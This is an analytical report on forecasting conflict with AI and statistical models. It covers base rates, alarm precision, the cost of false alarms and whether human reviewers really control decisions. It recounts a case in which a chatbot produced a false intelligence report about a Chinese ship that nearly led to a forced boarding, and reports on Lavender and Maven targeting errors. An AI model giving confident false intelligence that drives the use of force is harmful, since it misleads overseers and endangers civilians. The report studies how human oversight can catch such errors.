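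In February 2025 the advantage disappeared at the level of map cells. Both models had an error of about 50 deaths, several times DynAttn's error in most other months. M23 rebels had captured Goma, on Congo's border with Rwanda, at the end of January, and one cell on that border recorded 8,814 deaths over the test year. A single cell with about 5,700 unforeseen deaths in a month would produce an error of that size, so both models probably missed the same surge. Forecasts can fail when one side launches a large offensive, even in a war that has gone on for years, as the one in eastern Congo had.

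### Outbreaks after a long peace

New wars are harder to predict because peace is so common. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* reports that 87% of country-months have no conflict deaths. Modellers usually train a model to keep its average error low, and in a quiet country the safest way to do that is to predict peace every month. *The geometry of conflict* explains that the reward for catching a rare outbreak is too small to make up for the risk of a false alarm. The paper suggests scoring models separately in quiet areas, with a large reward for each outbreak they catch.

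Wars also begin with decisions by a few people. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) points out that leaders' intentions are hard to work out even with good secret intelligence. It also mentions the fruit seller whose self-immolation set off the Arab Spring. The paper concluded in April 2025 that no AI system could reliably and consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints. AI has improved a great deal since then, but it still has few outbreaks of war to learn from.

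Suppose a model forecasts 1,000 country-months, each covering one month in one peaceful country, and war breaks out in 10 of them. The model predicts 8 of the outbreaks and wrongly flags about 50 of the 990 months in which peace holds. An official would receive about 58 alarms, of which 8, or about 14%, would be right.

This would be a very good model. An alarm raises the estimated risk of war from 1% to 14%, and the model misses only two wars. But the official sees about six false alarms for every correct one, and she may stop reading the alarms after the fourth or fifth false one.

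Most of the false alarms arise because war is rare. Suppose the same model, with the same skill, worked on 1,000 cases of which 200 turned violent. It would catch 160 of them and wrongly flag about 40 of the other 800, so 80% of its alarms would be right. Researchers often test models on cases more like these, where violence is common. For example, *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) uses 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine, and the fighting escalated in 21% of them. A good score on such a test is very weak evidence of how the same system would do in a country at peace.

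### What an accuracy figure can hide

Accuracy usually means the share of all cases that a model gets right. In the invented example, the model is right about 8 outbreaks and 940 peaceful months, so its accuracy is 94.8%. A model that never gave an alarm would score 99%.

In *Can Deep Learning Predict War, and Should It?*, Marwala writes that neural networks have predicted conflict with more than 75% accuracy, and that a model with 95% accuracy might influence military strategies and alliances. He doesn't give the base rates. The invented model is about 95% accurate, but 86% of its alarms are false. A general who heard only the accuracy figure could easily assume that an alarm meant a 95% chance of war.

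Officials also need to know at least the model's precision, which is the share of its alarms that are right (14% in the example), and its recall, which is the share of outbreaks it catches (80%). Lowering the alarm threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision, so a developer who reports only one of them can make almost any model look good.

Military systems need the same scrutiny. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite two as signs of what AI could offer: Raven Sentry, which the US military used to predict Taliban attacks in Afghanistan, and software from the company Rhombus Power that reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine. One correct prediction of an invasion proves little unless the company also discloses how many invasions the software predicted that never happened. To judge an accuracy claim for Raven Sentry, a government would need to know how many attacks it missed,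 how many of its warnings were false, and how close in time and place an attack had to be for a warning to count as correct. During the war, even a random warning of "an attack somewhere in this province within two weeks" would often have come true. Raven Sentry was also used only during a long war, so even an excellent record there would not show that it could predict the start of a new one.

### Choosing the right comparison

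The base rate depends on which cases an analyst treats as comparable. Rao (2026) argues in *Revenge of the Experts* that a rate covering every pair of countries makes almost any warning look alarmist, because most pairs have no quarrel. Rao instead starts from a record of international crises, in which leaders saw a serious threat, had little time, and faced a real possibility of fighting. Of the crises since 1945, 17% reached full-scale war and about another quarter led to serious clashes.

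Crises that began with violence led to serious clashes or war about 61% of the time, compared with about 19% for those that began with a non-violent military move, such as a mobilisation. So when a neighbour masses its troops, a forecast of an 80% chance of attack needs strong evidence besides the troops.

These rates are more useful to a cabinet in a crisis than to an aid agency planning for next year. They describe crises between states, while many of the wars aid agencies worry about are civil wars. They also apply only once leaders have noticed the danger, and by then much of the time for prevention has passed.

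### AI systems in forecasting contests

The best AI systems now roughly match the best human forecasters on general questions about the near future. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions in the spring of 2026. A score of zero would mean the teams were equal. The bots scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals' narrow win could easily have been luck. The bots had scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, so they have since closed nearly all of the gap.

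Other contests have had similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of more than 1,100 entrants in the spring Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. None of Metaculus's own bots reached the top ten in its spring contest for bots, so the best systems might have placed higher in the Cup.

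It is unclear how much of this skill carries over to conflict. Metaculus's examples of typical questions are how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing. The 99 questions fall into 17 categories, one of which is geopolitics, so they average about six per category, far too few to measure how well the bots forecast wars. Somebody also has to think of a question before a bot can answer it, and often nobody has asked about a war that surprises everyone. Many of the bots also search the news, which helps less in places that few reporters can reach.

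Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, tested whether two language models and a logistic regression, a simple statistical method, could predict if deaths over 30 days would exceed 130% of their recent level. The test covered 660 cases from 22 countries. The language models received only the country's name and the dates, while the regression received figures on recent violence but no country names. The table combines the results for all the countries.

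| Method | Escalations caught | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Give an alarm every time | 100% | 20% |
| Give an alarm if deaths are already rising fast | 33% | 29% |
| Logistic regression | 59% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 | 83% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 25% |

The language models' predictions seem to have been based on countries' reputations. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least news coverage for their level of violence, including Myanmar and South Sudan. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, so it missed all five escalations there, including Israel's in October 2023. When Nemkova added three months of figures on violent events to the prompts, both models did worse overall.

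Both language models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. The comparison is also not entirely fair, because the logistic regression had information about recent violence that the language models lacked in the main test. A current model that can search the news and run its own statistics would probably do much better. The regression's result is perhaps more discouraging, because 70% of its alarms were false even in a set of countries with frequent violence, and it was barely more precise than giving an alarm whenever deaths were already rising fast.

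Testing newer models on past wars is difficult because their training data may include how those wars turned out. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites research showing that telling a model to answer as if the outcome were unknown does not reliably fix this. The cleanest test is to forecast events that haven't happened yet, but this is slow when the events are rare. If four new wars begin each year, five years of live testing would give only about 20 outbreaks to judge a model by.

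### When a 14% chance is enough

Whether to act on an alarm depends on what acting costs and what it could save. Let p be the probability of conflict, C the cost of acting, and L the loss that acting would avert if the conflict came. The agency pays C either way, and on average it saves p × L. Acting is therefore worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, which means when

p > C ÷ L

Suppose early aid costs 1 unit and would avert a loss of 20. Acting on an alarm is then worthwhile if its chance of being right exceeds 1 ÷ 20, or 5%, so an alarm with a 14% chance easily qualifies. An agency that acted on all 58 alarms in the invented example would spend 58 units and avert losses of 8 × 20 = 160. If an intervention costs 1 unit but would avert a loss of only 2, the threshold is 50%, and the same alarm falls below it. Acting on all 58 would then cost 58 units and avert losses of 16.

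L is the loss that the action would avert, which may be much smaller than the whole cost of the war. If peace talks would stop one war in ten, L is a tenth of the war's cost, and the threshold is ten times as high. Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, use a related model in which a decision-maker chooses the number of interventions that minimizes the total cost of conflict and intervention. They estimate savings of more than $1 trillion if interventions work rather badly and $13 trillion if they work well. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the assumptions about the interventions.

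The 14% is also an average over all 58 alarms. Some might carry a 40% risk and others only 3%, and the agency should skip those below the 5% threshold for aid even though the average is above it. Similarly, if the agency lowered the alarm threshold to catch a ninth outbreak and got 100 more false alarms, only about 1% of the extra alarms would be right. That is below even the threshold for aid, so the agency should not act on them. An agency therefore needs the probability for each case as well as the alarm.

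### Harm from acting on a false alarm

The simple rule assumes that a false alarm wastes money and does nothing worse. That is roughly true of cash grants but clearly untrue of bombing. Let H be the harm that an action does if no conflict was coming. Acting is then worthwhile when p × L is greater than C + (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to

p > (C + H) ÷ (L + H)

With C at 1 and L at 20, the threshold rises quickly as the harm grows.

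| Harm done if the alarm is false (H) | Probability needed before acting |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 50 | 73% |

A 14% alarm passes in the first two rows and fails in the others, even though the action would avert the same large loss in all of them. Force can also kill people when the alarm is right, and those deaths reduce L.

Reversibility lowers H. If half of a harm of 10 can be undone, H falls to 5 and the threshold falls from 37% to 24%. A government can lift a sanction or bring peacekeepers home, although some of the damage will remain. Taking an action that nobody can undo also means giving up the chance to learn more first. VIEWS publishes a new forecast every month, so a government that waits can see whether the risk is still rising. Waiting is dangerous if the attack could come first, but with a year-ahead forecast, a month's delay will often do little harm.

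Harm to third parties raises the threshold a forecast should meet for a different reason. The people who choose the threshold rarely suffer from a false alarm. A defence minister may count fuel, missiles and the risk to her own pilots, but leave out the villagers under the flight path or the neighbouring country that takes in the refugees. Her H is then close to zero, which makes her threshold far too low. Aid can also harm people outside the decision, for example when a fund spends money on a false alarm in one country and has none left for a real war in another.

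No model can supply these values. Past data may show what a warehouse costs and perhaps how many families early cash protected, but how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one massacre is a political and moral choice. That choice belongs with officials who have a public mandate for the intervention and can be made to defend it, and the people who would bear the harm should have a say. Modellers can show how many alarms and misses each threshold would produce. If they simply pick the threshold with the best test score, they make the choice for everyone, probably without noticing.

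Passing the threshold also does not make using force lawful. A state could calculate that a first strike would save lives on average and still have no right to carry it out.

### Forecasts that change what happens

Acting on forecasts makes their accuracy harder to judge. Suppose an agency responds to all 58 alarms in the invented example and prevents four of the eight wars. Only four of the 58 alarms, or 7%, will then appear correct. If the agency prevented all eight wars, every alarm would look false, and a new director might reasonably question paying for the software.

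Retraining can make this worse. When the modellers add the new months to their data, they record the prevented wars as cases of peace. This weakens the link in the model between the warning signs and war, so its estimates fall and the agency may not send aid the next time the signs appear. The error is hard to correct because nobody observes what would have happened without the aid, as with the 2024 peace talks in Akobo.

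Military action can also turn forecasts into false alarms. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) tests a model on north-eastern Nigeria, where the army began a major offensive against the armed group Boko Haram in February 2015. Violence fell, and the forecasts proved wrong. According to the paper, the long-term risk never went away, so resources sent to the region might not have been wasted.

That is plausible for Nigeria, where Boko Haram survived the offensive, but one could excuse almost any bad forecast the same way. Calibration is a better check. Of the places to which a model gives a 14% risk, about 14% should see violence. If only 2% do, either prevention has been remarkably successful or the model overstates the risk. We can't tell which without a record of what people did after each alarm. VIEWS mostly lacks such a record, because its developers rarely learn how governments use its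 forecasts.

A published forecast can also seem more accurate than it is because it helped cause the violence it predicted. For example, it might lead investors to leave a country and the government to arm local militias, and fighting might follow as a result.

A preset rule makes it easier to estimate what aid does. If a fund always pays at a risk of 14% or more and never below that, provinces at 13% and 15% will be similar except that only the second group gets aid, so researchers can compare them. With only a few payments a year, it would take a long time to learn much, and the method fails if officials quietly make exceptions. When a committee decides each case on its merits, researchers usually can't make even this comparison.

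### Thin and distorted reporting

Conflict forecasts and the tests of their accuracy depend on records of violence. Nemkova compared the number of English-language news articles about conflict with the number of violent events ACLED recorded in each country between January 2020 and February 2026. Israel had 63.9 articles per recorded event, while Myanmar had 0.29. The true gap is probably wider, because ACLED tends to miss events in countries where journalists have little access.

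A model trained on such data may learn where people report violence instead of where the risk is. The Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *When Early Warning Is Built on Uncertain Data*, which draws on work in South Sudan, describes this as predicting visibility rather than vulnerability. If a charity opens a reporting network in one county, recorded attacks there will rise even if the real number stays the same. A preset rule could then send aid to that county and pass over a more dangerous one that nobody monitors. The records can also be hard to interpret. Some use number codes for a victim's sex with no key.

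Definitions can matter as much as missing reports. For 2021, ACLED counted 6,739 civilians killed in Mexico, while UCDP counted 28, mainly because ACLED includes killings by unidentified armed groups. A trigger set at 1,000 civilian deaths would have fired using ACLED's count but not UCDP's. Automated coding also introduces errors. One program coded a news story about a hippo attack in southern Africa as hostilities between Zimbabwe and the US.

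War also gives people reasons to distort the record. An army may hide its losses and exaggerate the enemy's, and a government may close roads and cut off the internet before an offensive. The number of recorded events can then fall just as the fighting gets worse. If money or troops depend on a forecast, both sides have another reason to interfere with its data.

Even good data arrives late. In the live VIEWS test, teams used data up to April 2024 to forecast the months from July onwards, so a coup in May would not have affected the forecasts. The organisers also planned to judge the results against UCDP's provisional counts, because the final counts would not be ready. An official who knows about a coup, or about a district that has stopped reporting, should be able to act on that knowledge even when the forecast stays low.

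## Whether a human reviewer really controls the decision

An official who knows of a coup too recent to be in the model's data can correct a bad forecast, but only if she notices the problem, has time to check it and is willing to disagree with the software. Most safeguards for conflict forecasting rely on officials to make such corrections. Researchers have hardly studied how officials review conflict forecasts, so the evidence comes mainly from military intelligence and targeting. It suggests that people catch many machine errors when they can compare the output with their own information, but may have little chance of catching them when they have only the output.

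### A false report about a Chinese ship

An analyst in the US military used AI to produce a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated in the military in the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

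Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, recounts what CNN's sources described. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which looked like any other. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and stopped the operation.

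The chatbot had the lowest level of authority. It gave information to an analyst, and people made every decision after that, yet they came close to boarding the ship by force. The commanders may not have known that they were relying on a machine's conclusion, because nothing in the format showed this. A government therefore can't assume that software has little influence on its decisions just because the software only provides information.

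Much about the AI's role is unknown. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, points out that CNN's account does not establish exactly how the analyst used AI to reach the conclusion or how the error was discovered. The chatbot may have invented the cargo, misread a real document or repeated a bad source, and the analyst's question may have suggested the answer. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that CNN did not specify the ship's cargo or destination. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its request for comment. The claim that the episode "almost started a war" is one source's opinion.

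Keating considers the case a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, but the analyst may instead have been rushed or had no other way to check the cargo. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of what it is based on.

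A human review eventually caught the error, but it is unclear whether officials went back to the evidence because of a routine check or because someone happened to have doubts. A routine check would probably catch the next error of this kind too, but next time someone might not have doubts. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before, though any that went unnoticed can't be counted.

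### The West Point experiment

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured how often people go along with a wrong answer by giving deliberately wrong advice to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who had taken the same test in a 2022 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries. To make the groups similar, they chose only respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

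Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They practised five times with feedback and no time limit. They then identified ten aircraft, five easier and five harder, with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden.

After giving an answer, participants usually received a recommendation and could change their minds. The recommendation came from either "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst". The source had either undergone extensive testing and training or was still being tested, and the recommendation was either right or wrong. These three differences produced eight kinds of advice. In a ninth condition, participants received no advice.

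The paper reports several measures that are easy to confuse.

| What the figure counts | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answer after advice, according to the summary statistics | 14% | 23% |
| Changed answer after advice, according to the main text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, apparently as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds in which the AI was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
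| Did not switch to correct AI advice, apparently as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Kahn and colleagues do not explain why the first two rows differ. In both, the public changed their answers 1.6 to 1.8 times as often as the cadets, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than either set of figures.

The fourth row is the best measure of whether a reviewer would stop a mistake. It covers only rounds in which the AI was wrong and participants could have seen the right answer. It adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI. The 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public. The figures in the third row are about half as large, probably because they also include rounds in which the AI was right.

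The last row probably makes both groups look far more stubborn than they were. The cadets had 516 easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice should have been right in about 258 of them. The paper counts 229 rounds in which they rejected correct advice, which would be almost nine in ten. More likely, the count includes cadets who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer. Their finding that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice is therefore weak.

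The same counts give a rough idea of whether the advice helped. If exactly half of it was right, the cadets switched to a correct answer about 29 times and to a wrong one 20 times. The public switched to a correct answer about 78 times and to a wrong one 143 times, so the advice left them worse off. The cadets' totals are too close to show whether the advice helped them, since the real split between right and wrong advice may not have been exactly even.

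### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in decision-making and AI may explain the difference. The cadets did have more background in AI and were more sceptical of it. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public leaned clearly the other way. But after the analysis controlled for group, people with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice.

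The groups also differed in skill. During practice, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, when guessing would give about 50%. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to listen to advice, but lack of skill is not a full explanation, because practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice either. Cadets may have been more motivated, since they expect to make such decisions in war and received a little course credit for taking part.

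The source of the advice, AI or human, made no significant difference to how often either group switched. This suggests that much of the switching came from a general willingness to take advice. If so, replacing the software with a human analyst who made the same errors would not have helped much.

The cadets switched more often when told that the adviser had been tested extensively (8.5% of rounds) than when told that it was still being tested (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, although the descriptions in the experiment were unrelated to whether the advice was right. Relying on such descriptions makes sense only if they are honest, and a company selling forecasting software has a reason to exaggerate its testing.

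### From aircraft to forecasts

The task took a median of 12 minutes, and no lives were at stake. The participants were students, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. Another problem is that chatbots became widely popular in the three years between the two tests. Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. That is true, but how far people trust an AI adviser might depend on it.

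The conditions were also unusually good for catching mistakes. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, and in the easier rounds they could compare the advice with a picture. An official who opens a dashboard usually sees the forecast before she has made her own estimate. She can't tell just by looking that a 14% risk of war is wrong, as a cadet can with a misidentified wing. At most, she can check the data behind the forecast and ask whether she knows something the data leave out.

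Most real software is also right more than half the time, which can make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found people followed wrong advice more often when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

The experiment also left out errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gave no warning. These may matter at least as much in conflict forecasting, because when the model misses a war, there is no recommendation for a reviewer to refuse.

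### What senior officers trust

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in an October 2023 experiment on trust in AI. These officers, mostly aged 36 to 55, are much closer to high-level decisions, and the American military draws its generals and admirals from this group.

Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army was using in a large war against an equally powerful enemy, and rated how much they trusted it. Lushenko, who teaches at the Army War College, randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much control people kept and how many civilians died. Because the features varied independently, he could estimate how each one affected trust.

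On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person. One officer wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision". Greater precision raised trust from 0.59 to 0.70. International regulation raised it by about 0.09 compared with no regulation, and American regulation raised it almost as much. The number of civilian deaths had the largest effect, and trust fell to 0.47 when deaths were highest.

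These officers don't want machines to decide alone, but the survey can't show how well they would supervise one. They didn't have to accept or refuse a recommendation, and Lushenko notes that the survey could not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. The officers also knew how many civilians had died, which affected their trust more than anything else, whereas a person reviewing a proposal to use force has to decide before anyone knows that number.

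The survey is also less directly about going to war than its title suggests. Officers rated a technology already in use on a battlefield, not a forecast that might persuade a government to start fighting. Lushenko argues that their attitudes probably carry over from tactics to strategy because senior officers deal with both. That is reasonable for a general preference for human control, but less convincing for trust in a prediction of what an adversary's leaders intend.

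Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers may approve systems they do not trust, and called this a serious problem. An officer might do so because a superior wants the system used, or because everyone else has already agreed. A signed order therefore doesn't prove that the signer believed the recommendation.

### Overruling a system that was right

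In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own mistaken judgment. But the US Navy's investigation found that the ship's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards them, so some of the crew may have misread the system instead of knowingly overruling it.

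Stanislav Petrov's refusal to believe a false missile alarm in 1983 is the usual argument for keeping a person in the loop. The best counterexample is the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 believing it was descending to attack, although the ship's system correctly showed it climbing. In both cases people had only minutes and relied on their own idea of how an enemy would behave. The power to disagree with the machine may have helped Petrov prevent a nuclear war, but it also contributed to the deaths of the 290 people on the airliner.

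Whether review makes decisions more accurate depends on how often the reviewer rejects bad advice and how often she rejects good advice. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. A reviewer rejects half of the 10 wrong ones and a tenth of the 90 right ones. She prevents 5 mistakes but makes 9 new ones. In general, review improves accuracy only if

c × (1 − a) > f × a

where a is the share of recommendations that are right, c is the share of wrong ones that the reviewer rejects, and f is the share of right ones that she rejects. When a is 90%, she has to reject wrong recommendations at more than nine times the rate at which she rejects right ones.

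The same reviewer would be very useful for forecasts of new wars, because a reviewer doesn't have to be especially good to improve a weak system. Of the 58 alarms in the earlier example, 8 were right and 50 were false. If she rejected 25 of the false alarms and 1 of the correct ones, 32 alarms would remain, and the share that were right would rise from 14% to about 22%.

A reviewer who lowers overall accuracy can still be worth having, because some mistakes are much worse than others. If the 100 recommendations were for air strikes, the reviewer would prevent 5 wrongful strikes and block 9 justified ones. This is worthwhile if a wrongful strike does more than 1.8 times as much harm as failing to carry out a justified one. For a fund that sends cheap cash grants, the same reviewer would probably do more harm than good.

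Experiments in other fields suggest that adding a person to an AI system often makes it somewhat less accurate. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks. Combining the two helped where people alone did better than the AI, presumably because they could tell when to ignore it. Lushenko cites this research as a reason to doubt that greater trust in AI will produce better decisions. Few of the experiments resembled a cabinet meeting or an aid committee, so they are only a rough guide to either.

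These findings apply differently to ongoing wars and new ones. In a long war with good records, a model may well predict next month's deaths more accurately than a desk officer, and her corrections could make the forecast worse. Before a new war, a country expert may know about a split in the army that no dataset records. As models improve, reviewers will probably improve fewer forecasts, but arguments for human review based on responsibility for the decision would still apply.

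### When there is too much to review

Israel's Lavender system identifies suspected members of Hamas for possible attack. Keating cites a report in the Israeli magazine +972 that, early in the Gaza war, staff often acted as a "rubber stamp" for its output, despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10% of the time. Renic cites a figure of 20 seconds per recommendation. At that rate, one person could get through 1,000 names in less than six hours. If 10% were wrong, 100 of those people would be misidentified.

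Kahn and colleagues think the early claim that reviewers had only seconds was probably wrong, given later reporting by *The Washington Post*. In their view, the way Israel used Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

If they are right, the reviewers were following a policy rather than neglecting their work, but the policy still left them with little control. A reviewer who checks only whether each name meets a threshold set by commanders is applying the commanders' decision, however long she takes.

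On the first day of the war with Iran, an American strike on a school in Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating writes that the likely cause was outdated data in the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to find and manage targets, though the system's exact role is still in question. If a database still lists a building as a military site, a reviewer who checks the recommendation against that database will find that they match. More time would help her only if she used it to check another source, such as a recent photograph.

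US forces struck about 1,000 targets that day. Software lets a small staff handle that many. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, one American unit used Maven with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. That is an impressive reduction in staff, but it also removes most of the people who might have noticed something wrong. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control as AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

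Civilian agencies have a similar problem. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight. He argued that these policies can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable because a person is nominally in charge. Green would require an agency to show evidence that its oversight works before using the algorithm.

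This demand is sensible for a welfare office with thousands of past cases. It is much harder to meet for decisions about war, because there are few cases and people argue for decades over which decisions were right. A government could still test its reviewers on simpler matters, such as whether they notice an outdated map or a report with no source. Green's criticism doesn't justify removing the reviewer. If the person who approves an air strike catches only one error in ten, removing her would let that one through as well.

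### What a reviewer needs

How much time a reviewer needs depends on how hard the recommendation is to check. The cadets had seconds, but they rejected most of the wrong advice because they could check it by glancing at the aircraft. A reviewer can't check a ship's cargo at a glance. Reviewers of conflict forecasts have weeks or months, but that time has to cover every case. The 58 alarms in the earlier example come from about five months of forecasts for 200 countries, so a full-time analyst could spend well over a day on each. If she had to review all of ConflictForecast's roughly 65,000 map cells every month, she would have about nine seconds for each.

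Independent information probably matters most. In the Chinese ship case, officials could not see the mistake in the finished report and found it only when they examined the underlying intelligence. A second forecast may add little if both models were trained on the same ACLED records, but a call to a local peace committee or a clinic could reveal attacks missing from those records.

The reviewer also needs to know the subject. The West Point results give little reason to think that general knowledge of AI is enough, and checking was possible there only because people could recognise an aircraft. To check a conflict forecast, a reviewer might need to know which militia controls a road, or that an army always moves troops before the harvest. She should also know where the model tends to fail. An analyst who knows that a model often wrongly flags quiet districts near active fighting will treat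 an alarm there differently from one in the middle of a peaceful region.

None of this helps if the reviewer isn't free to refuse. Kahn and colleagues warn that written procedures could require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, which would produce the same errors even if nobody were biased. Pressure can also be informal. An official who wrongly overrules an alarm will face a record showing that the software warned her, but if she approves a response to a false alarm, she can blame the software. Unless her superiors accept that some refusals will be mistaken, approving is safer for her career.

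Meeting one of these conditions doesn't easily make up for missing another. The crew of the Vincennes had training, their own sensors and full authority to hold fire, but they had very little time and strongly believed they were under attack. A desk officer with three months to decide has enough time, but can't check the forecast independently if the dashboard is the only source. A refusal also has to come while somebody can still act on it. The officials who discovered the false report about the Chinese ship could call off the operation because nobody had yet gone aboard.

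## Designs that try to keep human judgment effective

Researchers have proposed several designs that would give reviewers of conflict forecasts more knowledge, independent information or time. Hardly anyone has tested these designs on decisions about conflict, so most of the evidence comes from other fields or from the people who built the systems.

### Putting experts in charge

In her brief for Erskine's policy report, Jenny Davis proposes putting senior military and intelligence experts at the centre of decisions about force, a plan she calls "experts-in-the-loop". The state would teach them enough about AI to understand how it works, and keep training and assessing them in their own subjects. She rejects both full automation and review led by technicians.

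Suppose a model raises its estimate of the risk of a coup because armoured vehicles are moving towards a capital. A technician can confirm that the satellite feed works and that the software hasn't counted the same vehicles twice. A specialist on the country may know that the army holds a parade there every year, which could explain the vehicles. But she might miss a change in a data supplier's definition of an attack, which the technician would probably notice, so experts still need technical staff beside them. In another brief in the report, Chiodo, Müller and Sienknecht add that organisations often overlook the "integrators" who fit the software into their work and have to understand both its developers and its users.

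In research summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, people made better decisions when they could consider extra information and overrule a system's recommendations. According to the summary, this is more feasible where people have training and experience in deciding without the software.

Maintaining that experience takes a lot of time, which is harder to justify once the software makes the experience seem unnecessary. If a desk officer spent two hours a month on her own forecast for each of ten countries before opening the dashboard, it would take about an eighth of her working time. Expertise also doesn't guarantee a good forecast, as the invasion of Ukraine showed.

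### Experts who train the software

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has explored involving experts much earlier. In *Harnessing the potential of human-in-the-loop artificial intelligence for risk anticipation*, Oliva and McQuinn (2023) use "human in the loop" more broadly than usual. Experts help to build the system, keep correcting it and check its findings, but the design doesn't necessarily include a step at which a person approves or refuses an action.

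Their main example is a study of the Taliban's use of Twitter before the group took over Afghanistan in August 2021. The researchers began with 63 accounts that belonged to Taliban leaders, spokespersons and declared members. Conflict experts picked out influential accounts, images and phrases to help map the wider network. They then checked the results and updated the system as new memes and expressions appeared. The researchers found preliminary evidence that the Taliban had coordinated its online campaign with its military operations. But they were working with past data and already knew that the government had fallen, so the study doesn't show that the system would have warned anybody in time.

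For Ukraine, weapons specialists from the Small Arms Survey helped train software to recognise weapons and the insignia of armed groups in pictures from social media. They chose weapons that would be hard to identify in poor images. Oliva and McQuinn report that the software could reliably tell these weapons apart, but they give no error rates. Counting weapons is also very different from forecasting an outbreak of violence.

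Having experts teach the system suits conflicts that change faster than a model's training data. The data for a model trained in January won't include a slogan that an armed group adopts in June, but an expert who follows the group can add it. Oliva and McQuinn write that such teams of people and AI do better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments and found the opposite on average, although experts who teach a system may contribute more than reviewers who can only accept or reject its advice.

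An expert who trains the system is also less independent when she reviews its alarms. If she has never heard of a new militia, her labels will omit it, the alarms will then miss it, and she won't notice the omission. A ministry with another expert could give the review to that person instead. Oliva and McQuinn also mention concerns that these tools could lead to "surveillance humanitarianism" and disempower the communities they are supposed to help.

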